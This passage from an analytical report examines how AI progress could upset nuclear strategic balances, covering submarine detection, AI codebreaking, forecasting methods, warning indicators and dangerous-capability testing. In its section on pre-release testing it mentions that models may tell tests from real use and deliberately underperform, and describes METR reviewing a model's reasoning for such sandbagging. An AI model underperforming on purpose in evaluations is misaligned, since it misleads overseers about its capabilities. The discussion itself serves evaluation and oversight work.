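They could also add shortcuts that skipped steps. They discussed how a crisis might develop, but kept their numbers private.

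For one of the China crises, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the top step, all-out nuclear war, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened once a second, the wait for such a war would be about 11 seconds by one participant's figures and more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

Part of this comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10 percent chance gets one in 100,000 for all five, while someone who gives each step 1 percent gets one in ten billion. The same happens with the five conditions an AI capability must meet to upset a strategic balance.

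The participants disagreed about how nuclear wars start and spread. Each tended to think one route to all-out war was much more likely than any other, and on average they gave that route a probability of 70 to 75 percent. But for every crisis, the participants between them named five to eight different routes as the most likely. They disagreed about whether the original quarrel would still matter after somebody had used a nuclear weapon and, to a lesser extent, about whether anyone could then stop the escalation. Nuclear specialists and professional forecasters didn't differ systematically.

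Kwong, Bartoux and Acton conclude that the uncertainty comes mainly from escalation, not from the method. That seems right for the disagreement over routes, but less so for the most extreme estimates. Some participants were still struggling with conditional probabilities during the exercise, and anyone who left out the shortcuts could easily end up with a tiny total. The researchers doubt that some of the smallest estimates differ meaningfully.

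The participants agreed more on where prevention would help. On average, their figures implied that if an adversary alerted its nuclear forces, there was a 40 to 45 percent chance it would do so before 100 more people had died. The researchers therefore suggest paying more attention to preventing early alerts. One motive for an alert that participants discussed was fear that the country's own nuclear weapons would not survive, so doubts about whether submarines can stay hidden could matter at this step.

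*Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022) describes a Metaculus exercise from that year in which forecasters with excellent records estimated how likely the United States and China each were to make neural networks an essential part of their nuclear command systems by 2028. The median answers were 20 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China, even though the forecasters thought China was more likely to do it.

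The question counted only cases that became public by 2038. One forecaster gave the United States a 60 percent chance of doing it and a 35 percent chance that the public would find out if it did, for a combined 21 percent. For China, the forecaster's figures were 70 percent and 15 percent, for a combined 11 percent or so. Reading the combined figures as estimates of what the two militaries would do would understate the risk and reverse the order of the countries.

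A question about whether any navy can follow a rival's missile submarines would have the same defect, probably in a worse form. It could resolve as "no" for decades even though a navy had the ability.

### Short questions and conditional ones

None of these studies scored forecasts of whether anyone would detect missile submarines or break a widely used code. The missing scores matter most for cryptography, where a few dozen well-chosen questions asked in 2025 could have been settled by now. For example, forecasters could have estimated the chance that an AI model would break a full-strength candidate for a new standard before the end of 2026. Accurate forecasts would have shown who understood the subject before the December warnings.

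Short-range questions give forecasters feedback while they can still use it. They also make people with opposite long-range views say where they expect the near future to differ. The lack of correlation in the 2022 tournament is a serious objection to relying on short-range questions, but that tournament's questions ranged from hydrogen prices to bioweapons. Questions about steps towards the event being forecast might be more informative, though this still needs testing.

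Conditional questions connect a short-term forecast to a long-term one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that missile submarines will no longer be able to hide by 2045, and a 20 percent chance that somebody will publish a convincing long-range detection test by 2028. The forecaster might put the chance that submarines can no longer hide at 34 percent if the test appears and 4 percent if it doesn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, these average to 10 percent (0.2 × 34 + 0.8 × 4 = 10). In 2028 the forecaster would switch to one of those two estimates. Figures of 12 and 9.5 percent would also average to 10, but then the forecaster would learn little by waiting for the test.

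A conditional forecast also can't be scored if its condition is never met. The Carnegie Endowment paper cites Bob Woodward's account that, in autumn 2022, American intelligence estimated a 50 percent chance that Russia's president would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The Russians withdrew in November without being encircled, so the estimate was never tested. It still appears to have prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

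### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute compares the two on ForecastBench. Half its questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and software generates the rest from public data. In an earlier round, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

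In July 2026, a little earlier than expected, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, written before those results, argued that the gap was still large on market questions, with Brier scores of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in this comparison. By July, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on these questions too.

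Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raises a more awkward objection, which also applies to people. Forecasters on ForecastBench can see the market's current price when they answer. Of the 527 tested by August, 442 did worse than they would have by copying that price, and none clearly beat it. There is no actively traded market on whether the Pacific will become transparent, so a system that is good at adjusting prices would have no price to start from.

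Metaculus runs contests between AI bots and ten professional forecasters. The bots can't see the professionals' predictions. A score of zero means that a team of the top ten bots did as well as the professionals, and a negative score means it did worse. The top-ten team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. In the summer 2026 contest it scored −0.26, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding weaker bots made the result much worse.

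These contests mostly reward the kind of forecasting that AI systems can practise. A typical question in the spring contest was how many cars Tesla would deliver in three months. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to favour the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sensible for most questions, but a bot that followed it closely would have been slow to expect the mathematical results of 2026.

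AI systems add to forecasts of strategic balances mainly by answering questions cheaply and often. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system could estimate hundreds of narrow questions about sonar, batteries and cryptography every week, and show which estimates had changed. It could also answer the same question under many assumptions. Alexander lists such conditional forecasting among the abilities researchers still have to test, so those answers need more caution than the ones about car deliveries.

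AI systems, like people, have few outcomes to learn from or be scored against. A thousand estimates of the chance of nuclear war this year will all be scored against one result, and a system that reads only public documents can't learn from the secret tracking of a submarine.

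## Which indicators could give warning

Until a forecast's target date, people can watch for indicators, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that are more likely to appear if a shift is coming than if it is not. A navy that wanted to expose a rival's missile submarines would have to put so much equipment in the sea that outsiders would probably notice some of it years ahead. An attacker with a new codebreaking method, however, might not need anything that outsiders could see.

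### How analysts use indicators

Indicator tracking is one of 12 techniques in *A Tradecraft Primer*, which the CIA published in 2009. According to a summary called *Indicators or Signposts of Change*, analysts begin with competing hypotheses and list the events they would expect to see if each were true. They review the lists regularly to see which events have occurred. When analysts disagree, the lists let them argue about whether a listed event has happened instead of about whose judgement is better. Choosing the events in advance matters because almost any news can seem to fit a theory afterwards.

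Analysts can use such lists without numbers, but numbers show how far a sign should move a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5 percent chance that by 2035 some navy will be able to follow all of a rival's missile submarines at sea. One sign on the list is that a navy tries out a batch of undersea sensors and then orders a much larger one. The forecaster thinks this is 60 percent likely if the shift is coming and 20 percent likely if it isn't. If *p* is the starting probability, *a* the chance of the sign with a coming shift and *b* the chance of it without one, then after seeing the sign

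P(shift) = *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

This gives 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.19), or about 14 percent. Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, and here it is three. The forecaster's odds were 1 to 19 and are now 3 to 19. A second, independent sign of equal strength, such as a published sea trial with a much longer detection range, makes the odds 9 to 19, or about 32 percent.

The second sign adds less evidence if both signs have the same cause. A larger defence budget could pay for both the sensors and the trial, even if neither worked very well. Suppose that, once the sensors have been ordered, the trial is 75 percent likely if a shift is coming and 50 percent likely if not. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and the estimate rises from 14 percent to 19 percent instead of 32 percent.

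Signs that don't appear are evidence too. If the navy never places the larger order, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, and the original 5 percent falls to about 2.6. Absent signs are easy to overlook when the list is long. A forecaster might start at the same 5 percent and watch 20 independent signs, each 30 percent likely with a coming shift and 10 percent likely without one. If four appear and the forecaster counts only those, she multiplies the odds by 3⁴, or 81, and ends up at 81 percent. But each of the 16 absent signs multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.9, and including them brings the probability down to about 7 percent.

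Analysts may also see the signs and stay silent. A CIA paper on strategic surprise, released in 2016, lists several reasons, including fear of crying wolf, of being wrong, of upsetting a consensus and of annoying superiors. The fear of crying wolf has some basis. If an analyst raises an alert whenever a well-calibrated estimate reaches 14 percent, about six alerts in seven will be false alarms. The alerts can still be worthwhile if the precautions are small compared with the loss they might prevent, but the analyst should explain this before the first false alarm.

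### AI's ability to do research

General measures of AI's research ability are the earliest signs available, since they can change years before anyone builds a sensor, but they are also the least specific.

OpenAI has published some of the most detailed figures. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. Before June, the agents' total running time was still below the humans' total working time. These figures measure effort, not results. OpenAI warns that the tasks AI does worst will take up a growing share of researchers' time, and that computing power may become a tighter limit.

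Success rates are closer to what a forecaster wants. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finished research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13 to 35 percent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). But researchers may have learned to avoid giving agents the tasks they fail, which would raise the rate even if the agents hadn't improved. The rate could also understate improvement, since people often give harder work to an assistant they have come to trust.

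Another measure is perplexity, which comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It measures how uncertain the model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that all AI companies should report perplexity. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code.

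In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated with a colleague at METR that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the new rate, the loss falls as much in nine months as it did in about five years at the old rate.

This looks like a sign that AI research has sped up dramatically, but a backlog of improvements would be a more ordinary explanation. LessWrong user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. The improvements accumulated over that time could have all arrived together in the spring. A backlog can be cleared only once, so if the loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, this explanation will become much harder to believe.

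The measure also misses progress made after pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the measure hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the AI progress between 2023 and 2025 came from later stages of training, so a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) publishes Anthropic's loss curve and agrees that loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't cover reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code.

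Other measures disagree about when, or whether, progress sped up. Two broader indexes of ability show no break in 2026 matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this may be because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* analysed an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of models that reason at length before answering, and found no speed-up in one of four measures. That test allowed only five attempts and no outside tools. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, at different times, so an observer who combines the two can mistake two separate jumps for continuing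 acceleration.

The gap between tests and real work is also large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of task that benchmarks imply AI can complete with 80 percent reliability with figures from inside OpenAI. For September 2026, the benchmarks implied 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. Some of the difference may arise because researchers give AI tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. Still, a forecaster who used the benchmark figure in a model of sonar research would probably expect results much too soon.

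This evidence of AI progress should change a forecast about submarines only slightly, because AI research ability would probably keep rising whether or not submarines were about to become easy to detect. If continued progress is 99 percent likely when such a shift is coming and 90 percent likely when it is not, seeing that progress raises a 5 percent estimate only to about 5.5 percent. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic, but that is progress in AI, and sonar research has other bottlenecks. AI's mathematical results of 2026 deserve more weight in forecasts about encryption, because breaking a code is a mathematical problem.

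### Progress in sonar and codebreaking

Published results in the relevant field are a more specific indicator. For submarines, the most informative result would be the range at which a sensor detected a quiet submarine at sea. That range means little without the submarine's noise level, the water conditions and the number of false alarms. A forecaster could decide in advance to treat a doubling of the best published range under comparable conditions as a warning sign, and to exclude simulated results.

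Dramatic news can be a misleading indicator. O'Connor mentions that Ukraine hit a Russian Kilo-class submarine in December 2025 with an underwater drone called Sea Baby, but the submarine was moored in the port of Novorossiysk, so the Ukrainians didn't have to search an ocean for it. The attack is a good reason to protect harbours better, but it barely affects the chance that anyone can find a submarine on patrol.

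Codebreaking has better public records, because anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors. The record rose from the 129 digits of RSA-129 in 1994 to 250 digits in February 2020, an average gain of about 4.7 digits a year. At that rate, it would reach the 617 digits of a 2,048-bit key, a common size today, only around the end of the century. This trend is useful as a baseline rather than as a forecast. It would reach 350 digits in about 2041, so a 350-digit record in 2027 would be about 14 years early and would strongly suggest a new method.

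Public records give good warning of what university researchers and companies that publish can do, but not of what an intelligence agency can do. Sonar trial results can stay secret for decades, and a government that found a better factoring method would have strong reasons not to enter a public contest.

### What navies are fielding

Britain announced in November 2026 that it would spend £90 million on Atlantic Net, a network of uncrewed vessels, underwater sensors and AI analysis for tracking Russian submarines. Ocean Infinity, a private company, will help develop and run it, and the defence minister Luke Pollard expects it to start work in 2027 (Schuler 2026, *UK Launches 'Atlantic Net' to Track Russian Submarines and Protect Undersea Cables*).

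Atlantic Net's budget gives a rough idea of what the network can do. If Britain spent it all on sensors at $1 million each, it could buy a little over a hundred. If each could hear a quiet submarine at 20 kilometres, which is generous, they would cover less than 1 percent of an area of 20 million square kilometres. Placed in a line, they would cover more than 4,000 kilometres, much farther than the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Atlantic Net could therefore be a useful barrier against submarines entering the Atlantic without threatening those already hidden there. The wider programme, Atlantic Bastion, is also meant to help protect Britain's own missile submarines.

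Navies regularly buy new sensors, so the Royal Navy's first order for a sensor network is weak evidence that a breakthrough is near. A much larger second order would be stronger evidence, because the Royal Navy would by then have seen secret results from the first network, and outsiders could infer something about those results from its spending.

The US Navy's test of AI sonar off Hawaii in July 2026 mainly shows how AI can save labour. Helicopters dropped sonobuoys, floating microphones that radio back the sounds they pick up, and a Lockheed Martin system called SensorMAX helped the crews identify targets. Peck quotes Lockheed as saying that a crew can follow eight buoys at once, twice as many as before, and that operators can teach the system a new sound in under five minutes. Once somebody has identified a foreign submarine, every aircraft could have the submarine's sound signature almost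 immediately. But Lockheed gave no detection ranges, and a helicopter still has to drop its buoys near a submarine before the crew can hear it.

China's plans are much larger. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a five-layer network of sensors from the seabed to space. They see an early demonstration in an August 2025 exercise near Vladivostok, where Chinese and Russian forces linked their communications and shared data on the sea, the weather and the positions of vessels and aircraft. The exercise doesn't show whether the network has moved beyond the research and prototyping that Horowitz described, because two navies can share data without having detected a submarine that was trying to hide.

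Some of the evidence about China would be harder to fake than the rest. In September 2025 the Chinese armed forces paraded two very large underwater drones, the HSU100 and the AJX002, through Beijing. Bruce Jones of Brookings told O'Connor that there is no real way to know whether such drones are operational or "a form of misdirection". Satellite images also show a large ship under construction in Shanghai that analysts believe will launch and recover underwater drones. Building such a ship as a bluff would cost far more than parading a model on a truck. China is also surveying the seabed of the western Pacific on a huge scale. Those surveys would help it place sensors, but companies that want to mine the seabed need them too.

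### What informed people do

Outsiders can't see secret trial results, but they can watch how governments react to them. A government that learned its submarines were exposed might move their patrols closer to home, escort them more heavily, or spend more on other nuclear forces. Soviet submarines withdrew to home waters in the 1970s and 1980s, although longer-range missiles would have made that attractive anyway. Horowitz argues that nervous states automate their nuclear forces, which suggests also watching for signs such as a country giving its local commanders more freedom to launch.

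Deadlines for replacing a code are easier to follow than patrols, since the government has to tell users about them. In December 2026, the NSA called for faster migration. This was stronger evidence than any benchmark because the agency had seen the undisclosed weaknesses, but it was a late warning because they had already been discovered. The White House had already shortened some deadlines in June because of quantum computers, so observers can't tell from a changed date alone which threat the government has in mind.

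A halt in publication can be a warning sign. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin that the silence probably meant the Americans were working on a bomb, and he was right.

A research group's silence is more surprising if the group used to publish often. If a group's papers appear at random at an average of six a year, the chance of a year without any is e⁻⁶, or about one in 400. For a group that averages one a year, it is 37 percent. Even a surprising silence can have an ordinary explanation, such as a lost grant or a professor who has moved. It would be a stronger warning if several prolific groups in one country stopped publishing on submarine wakes at about the same time. AI companies already keep much of their work private, so their silence is less informative than a university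 department's.

Inaction can also be a sign. The United States is still buying 12 Columbia-class submarines, which suggests that officials with access to secret assessments expect the submarines to stay hidden. This is fairly weak evidence, because large naval programmes are hard to stop and the people who run them have an interest in continuing. The officials may also be wrong, as German commanders were in the Second World War when they kept trusting their codes long after the Allies had broken them.

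### Measuring a country's computing

Pruet and colleagues suggest two measures that might show which country could make discoveries fastest. National Inference Compute would be the rate at which a country can sustain AI output of a given quality. Specifying the quality matters because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Compute Mobilization Latency would be the time it takes for a country's computing capacity to become available after its government decides to use it for a national purpose.

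A country with less computing could be ahead for months if it can mobilise faster. Suppose one country has 10 units of computing, spread over many companies, and needs 180 days to redirect them, while its rival has 3 units and needs 20 days. Once both have redirected their computing, the first has done 10(*t* − 180) units of work by day *t* and the second 3(*t* − 20), so the first catches up only after about 249 days. Its larger total would not help it in a crisis lasting weeks.

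Outsiders could estimate the first measure from chip sales, satellite images of data centres and electricity use. They would mostly have to guess the second, because it depends on contracts, laws and how well officials and companies work together. Neither measure shows what the computers are doing, which is a serious limitation. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its most advanced model, Astra. The following week, the computing used for that class of model in one kind of training fell by 59 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed capacity. OpenAI found that the total had hardly changed, so someone monitoring its electricity use would probably not have noticed the shift.

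A country could switch a data centre from customer service to codebreaking in the same way, so the two measures are more useful for estimating what a country could do than for warning of what it is doing. They might still help set the starting probability, since a country with very little computing power is unlikely to make such discoveries first.

### Testing models before release

AI companies usually finish training a model months before the public can use it. Testing the model for dangerous abilities during that time could give the earliest specific warning of a new codebreaking method. OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August because preliminary evidence suggested it might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's safety framework. Testing unreleased models also led to the discovery of the undisclosed weaknesses in encryption.

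Warning time depends mainly on how far behind a rival is. If a rival's models are eight months behind and the company needs a month to confirm and report a result, defenders get about seven months. They could protect the most important systems in that time, but replacing every code in a country would take far longer.

Pruet and colleagues argue that useful warning requires some ability to look ahead, beyond assessing what existing models can do. A graded series of tests could help. Suppose a cipher scrambles its data 12 times, and three successive models, six months apart, break versions that scramble it 5, 6 and 7 times. If the trend continued, a model would break the full cipher about two and a half years after the third. It would probably take longer, because each extra scramble usually makes an attack much harder, though a new idea could let a model skip several steps at once.

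In a similar test for submarines, researchers could add a submarine sound to recordings of ocean noise and make it fainter until the model can't detect it. Detecting sounds 6 decibels fainter than the navy's existing software can would be a clear sign of progress. The relevant recordings are secret, so a navy would have to run the test or share its data.

Tests can miss abilities. A model may fail a problem when given little computing time but solve it when given much more. Models are also getting better at telling tests from real use, so one might deliberately do badly. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to read the model's written reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). It also asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about how it had trained and tested the model. METR expected this approach to need considerable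 work as models improved. By November 2026, the abilities most relevant to AI research had become harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The warning may also never reach outsiders. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from a report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. A company has good reasons to keep a new attack on a code secret, but it could still publish how many of its graded tests a model passed.

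### Discoveries that leave nothing to see

The main objection to relying on indicators is that the most important AI discoveries may not produce any. The atomic bomb needed factories, mines, thousands of workers and eventually a test that other countries could detect. Pruet and colleagues observe that science's dependence on people has limited its speed and provided some transparency, which helped keep relations stable. An AI system might find a codebreaking method without any change visible from outside the building, and only a handful of people might know about it. Pruet and colleagues expect traditional warning signs to erode and entirely new ones to emerge, but they can't yet say what most of the new ones would be.

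Rivals would also try to mislead observers. A state that could track submarines would want to hide it, and one that couldn't might bluff. In the example of the sensor order, the sign was 60 percent likely with a coming shift and 20 percent likely without one. If a state with a real breakthrough hides half of its orders, the first figure drops to 30 percent. Seeing the sign then raises a 5 percent estimate only to about 7, and not seeing it lowers the estimate only to 4.4. If states without a breakthrough also bluff, so that the second figure rises to 40 percent, seeing the sign lowers the estimate to 3.8 percent. Boasts in state media about detecting submarines may likewise be slightly reassuring, because a state that could really do it would have good reason to keep quiet.

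The objection is much stronger for encryption than for submarines. An AI system could design a better sensor inside a data centre, but somebody would still have to build thousands of them, put them in the sea and connect them. Large systems can escape notice, as the United States kept the abilities of its underwater microphones secret for many years. Secrecy would be harder today because commercial satellites photograph shipyards every day. A country could still plausibly hide a network in its own coastal waters, but not one that covers the Pacific.

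Defenders can partly get around secrecy by studying their own models. If two countries have AI of similar quality, their unreleased models can probably make similar discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found weaknesses in encryption, which supports this. Pruet and colleagues note that AI models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so a country that is behind in the abilities people can see is probably behind in the others. This argument is convincing for cryptography, where the problems are public. It is weaker for sonar, where a rival may have better recordings of the submarines it is looking for, and it fails if the rival is ahead in AI.

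A state may also reveal a secret ability by using it. If a navy keeps turning up where a rival's submarines are, the rival will start to suspect that the navy can track them. But states take precautions against this. In the Second World War the Allies often sent a reconnaissance aircraft to a convoy they had located from decrypted messages, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it. A state could also save its new ability for a war, so that its use would give no warning until the war had begun.

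OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track how far AI is automating AI research. That would make American companies easier to monitor and might make rivals less afraid of what those companies were doing. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state which believes it has time to respond is less likely to strike first. But the proposal is the weakest of these replies to the secrecy objection, because a reporting law wouldn't bind a foreign intelligence agency, and it is hard to see how inspectors could check what a hostile state's data centres were computing.

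Defenders would be unwise to wait for a warning sign before replacing vulnerable encryption, but they can still use indicators to decide which systems to replace first and how much to spend on replacing them faster. Outsiders can reasonably expect some warning before a rival fields an ocean-wide network for detecting submarines, even if they learn nothing about the discovery that made it possible.

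### Indicators for the two balances

The two tables are the report's own synthesis. The ratios are rough judgements of how many times more likely each sign is if a shift is coming than if one isn't. Nobody has measured them, and a forecaster shouldn't simply multiply them where two signs could have the same cause.

For missile submarines, the shift is that some navy becomes able to follow all of a rival's boats at sea.

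| Indicator | Ratio | Could a state hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of AI research ability keep rising quickly | 1.1 | Yes, but companies publish many of them |
| A sea trial doubles the best published range against a quiet submarine | 3 | Easily |
| A navy that has used a first batch of AI-assisted sensors orders thousands more | 4 | With difficulty |
| A country abruptly changes its submarine patrols or expands its other nuclear forces | 3 | Partly |

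For encryption, the shift is that somebody becomes able to read messages protected by a widely used code.

| Indicator | Ratio | Could a state hide it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves more long-open problems in the mathematics behind codes | 2 | Yes, if its own researchers make the discovery |
| A public codebreaking record arrives ten or more years ahead of its trend | 5 | Easily, by not publishing |
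| A country greatly expands its storage of intercepted traffic | 1.2 | Mostly |
| Agencies with secret knowledge tell users to abandon a code at once | 10 | No, because users have to be told |

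## Why these forecasts go out of date

A forecast goes stale when its premises stop being true before its target date, which is different from being contradicted by events. Lowell Wood's prediction that submarines would probably be visible from space by 1995 was wrong, though nothing he had assumed about the sea changed in the meantime. The American plan to replace vulnerable codes by 2035 went stale because it was made with quantum computers in mind, and in 2026 AI models found weaknesses that apparently don't require one. The plan wasn't wrong, since replacing the codes was still good advice.

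If forecasters wrote down their assumptions, anyone can check today whether their forecast for 2050 is out of date, even though we won't know until 2050 whether it is wrong.

### The age of the AI in a study

People who study AI's effects on security have to start from the AI systems they can see, and then they need months to write, review and publish. If an ability doubles every *d* months and *L* months pass between the evidence and its publication, the ability has meanwhile grown by a factor of

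2^(*L*/*d*)

| Delay | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 18 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 36 months | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The delay keeps growing after publication. If a study took 18 months to publish and a planner reads it 18 months later, the total delay is three years, and the last row applies. The formula assumes that the trend holds, and it applies only to quantities that can keep doubling, such as the length of task an AI can complete.

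The same arithmetic can be used to estimate how long a study's conclusions will hold. Suppose they hold until AI ability has grown more than eightfold. Eightfold growth is three doublings, so the conclusions last for 3*d* months after the evidence was current, where *d* is the doubling time in months. If the study is published 18 months after that date, its conclusions will hold for another 18 months if ability doubles every year, but will expire on publication if it doubles every six months. If ability doubles every three months, they will have expired nine months before publication.

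Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the spring of 2026, cites a 2017 survey to show how much experts disagree. The average AI researcher in the survey expected AI to be able to do mathematical research in about 45 years, with answers ranging from about 15 years to almost 85. Even 15 years would have meant 2032, but by October 2026 an AI model had found the main step in refuting a famous hypothesis without human help. The article also deliberately leaves out general-purpose AI and considers only algorithms for specific tasks.

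This weakens Horowitz's argument less than it might seem to, because he is mainly concerned with how governments behave when they doubt their second-strike capability, which doesn't depend on when AI can do mathematics. He also says that surveillance would become a greater risk if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. But a reader who took the 45-year estimate as current would have been badly misled.

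### From under 1 percent to 81 percent in nine months

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a test made of small turn-based games without instructions. People could solve all of them, while the leading AI systems scored below 1 percent in March 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted moves, and has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of moves the player makes with the number made by people playing for the first time.

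Zeng and colleagues give the best verified scores for March and July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, adds the September result, and Faisal (2026) reports the latest scores in *ARC Prize 2026*. All these scores come from the test's standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it selects.

| When | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
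| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| Early December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

A researcher who tested the models in March and published in November would have accurately reported that they failed almost completely, but by then the best models could do most of the test.

The March score was also a poor guide to how close success was. ARC Prize says the games require four abilities: exploring, building a model of the rules, setting goals, and planning. If a player needs all four at once and each independently works 30 percent of the time, the player succeeds 0.8 percent of the time. Tripling each ability's reliability to 90 percent raises the success rate 81-fold, to 66 percent. A system for tracking submarines could look equally hopeless until shortly before it worked, if a single advance improved all of its parts. Such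 an advance seems less likely at sea, where batteries, sensors and communications improve for different reasons.

A study can also understate the AI of its own day. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described running GPT-5.6 Sol so that it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long records of play. Zeng and colleagues went further by building software that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens, and use it to plan. By their own measurements, existing models then scored 95 to 99 percent on the public games, where Sol had scored 13 percent in the standard setup. A security analyst who had tried only the standard setup would have thought the models lacked this ability, when they only needed a different setup to show it.

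Comparing scores from different setups can exaggerate progress. Many people, including TNW in its earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. But Astra's setup preserved the model's reasoning between moves and Sol's did not, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That comparison implies a thirteenfold rise, while on the standard setup the score rose about eightfold between the two models.

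Assumptions about who has an ability can go out of date just as quickly. By early December, Frieder (2026) reported a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. The system used a free, openly available model, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. These conditions differ from the table's, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a forecast written in September that assumed only a few rich companies could do this would soon have been out of date. ARC Prize's *Results* still shows several smaller models from October and November below 6 percent, so the ability hadn't spread everywhere.

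### Other premises that fail

A study that goes through today's technologies one by one can't include those that nobody has invented. An expert who listed the threats to RSA in 1993 would have mentioned faster computers and better factoring methods, but not the quantum method that Peter Shor published the next year. Pruet and colleagues count Shor's method among the important disruptions that came as a surprise, and recall a similar change in AI. In 2006 researchers found it very hard to train neural networks with more than two hidden layers, but by 2012 a network with eight layers was setting records in image recognition. A 2006 study of sonar software would therefore have left out the kind of AI that navies are now testing.

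Forecasters often assume that science will continue at its past pace, partly for lack of anything better. Pruet and colleagues describe NATO research on long-term technology trends, which warns that AI could upset its timescales. They think the uncertainty is too great for anyone to say by how much. Assuming the old pace despite this uncertainty is cautious only for planners who would lose by acting too early. In autumn 2025, for example, the LEAP panel gave AI about a 10 percent chance of helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, close to what the past rate implied, and it happened within about 14 months. One such event doesn't prove that 10 percent was a bad estimate, but the past rate is no longer a good basis for the next forecast.

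A forecast can also go out of date because it tracks one way a balance could be upset while another emerges. When AI companies disclosed mathematical weaknesses in December 2026, the yearly survey of quantum-computing experts stopped being a guide to how long codes will last. Otto quotes the American agencies' statement, which lists the new threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing".

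A forecast can fail because people act on it. After Shor's discovery, experts warned that a large quantum computer would break most of the internet's encryption, and NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. If organisations finish replacing the vulnerable encryption before anyone builds such a computer, it will be able to break little except old recordings of encrypted traffic. Historians could then mistake the warning for a false alarm. Forecasters can avoid this by giving separate probabilities for what happens if defenders respond and if they don't.

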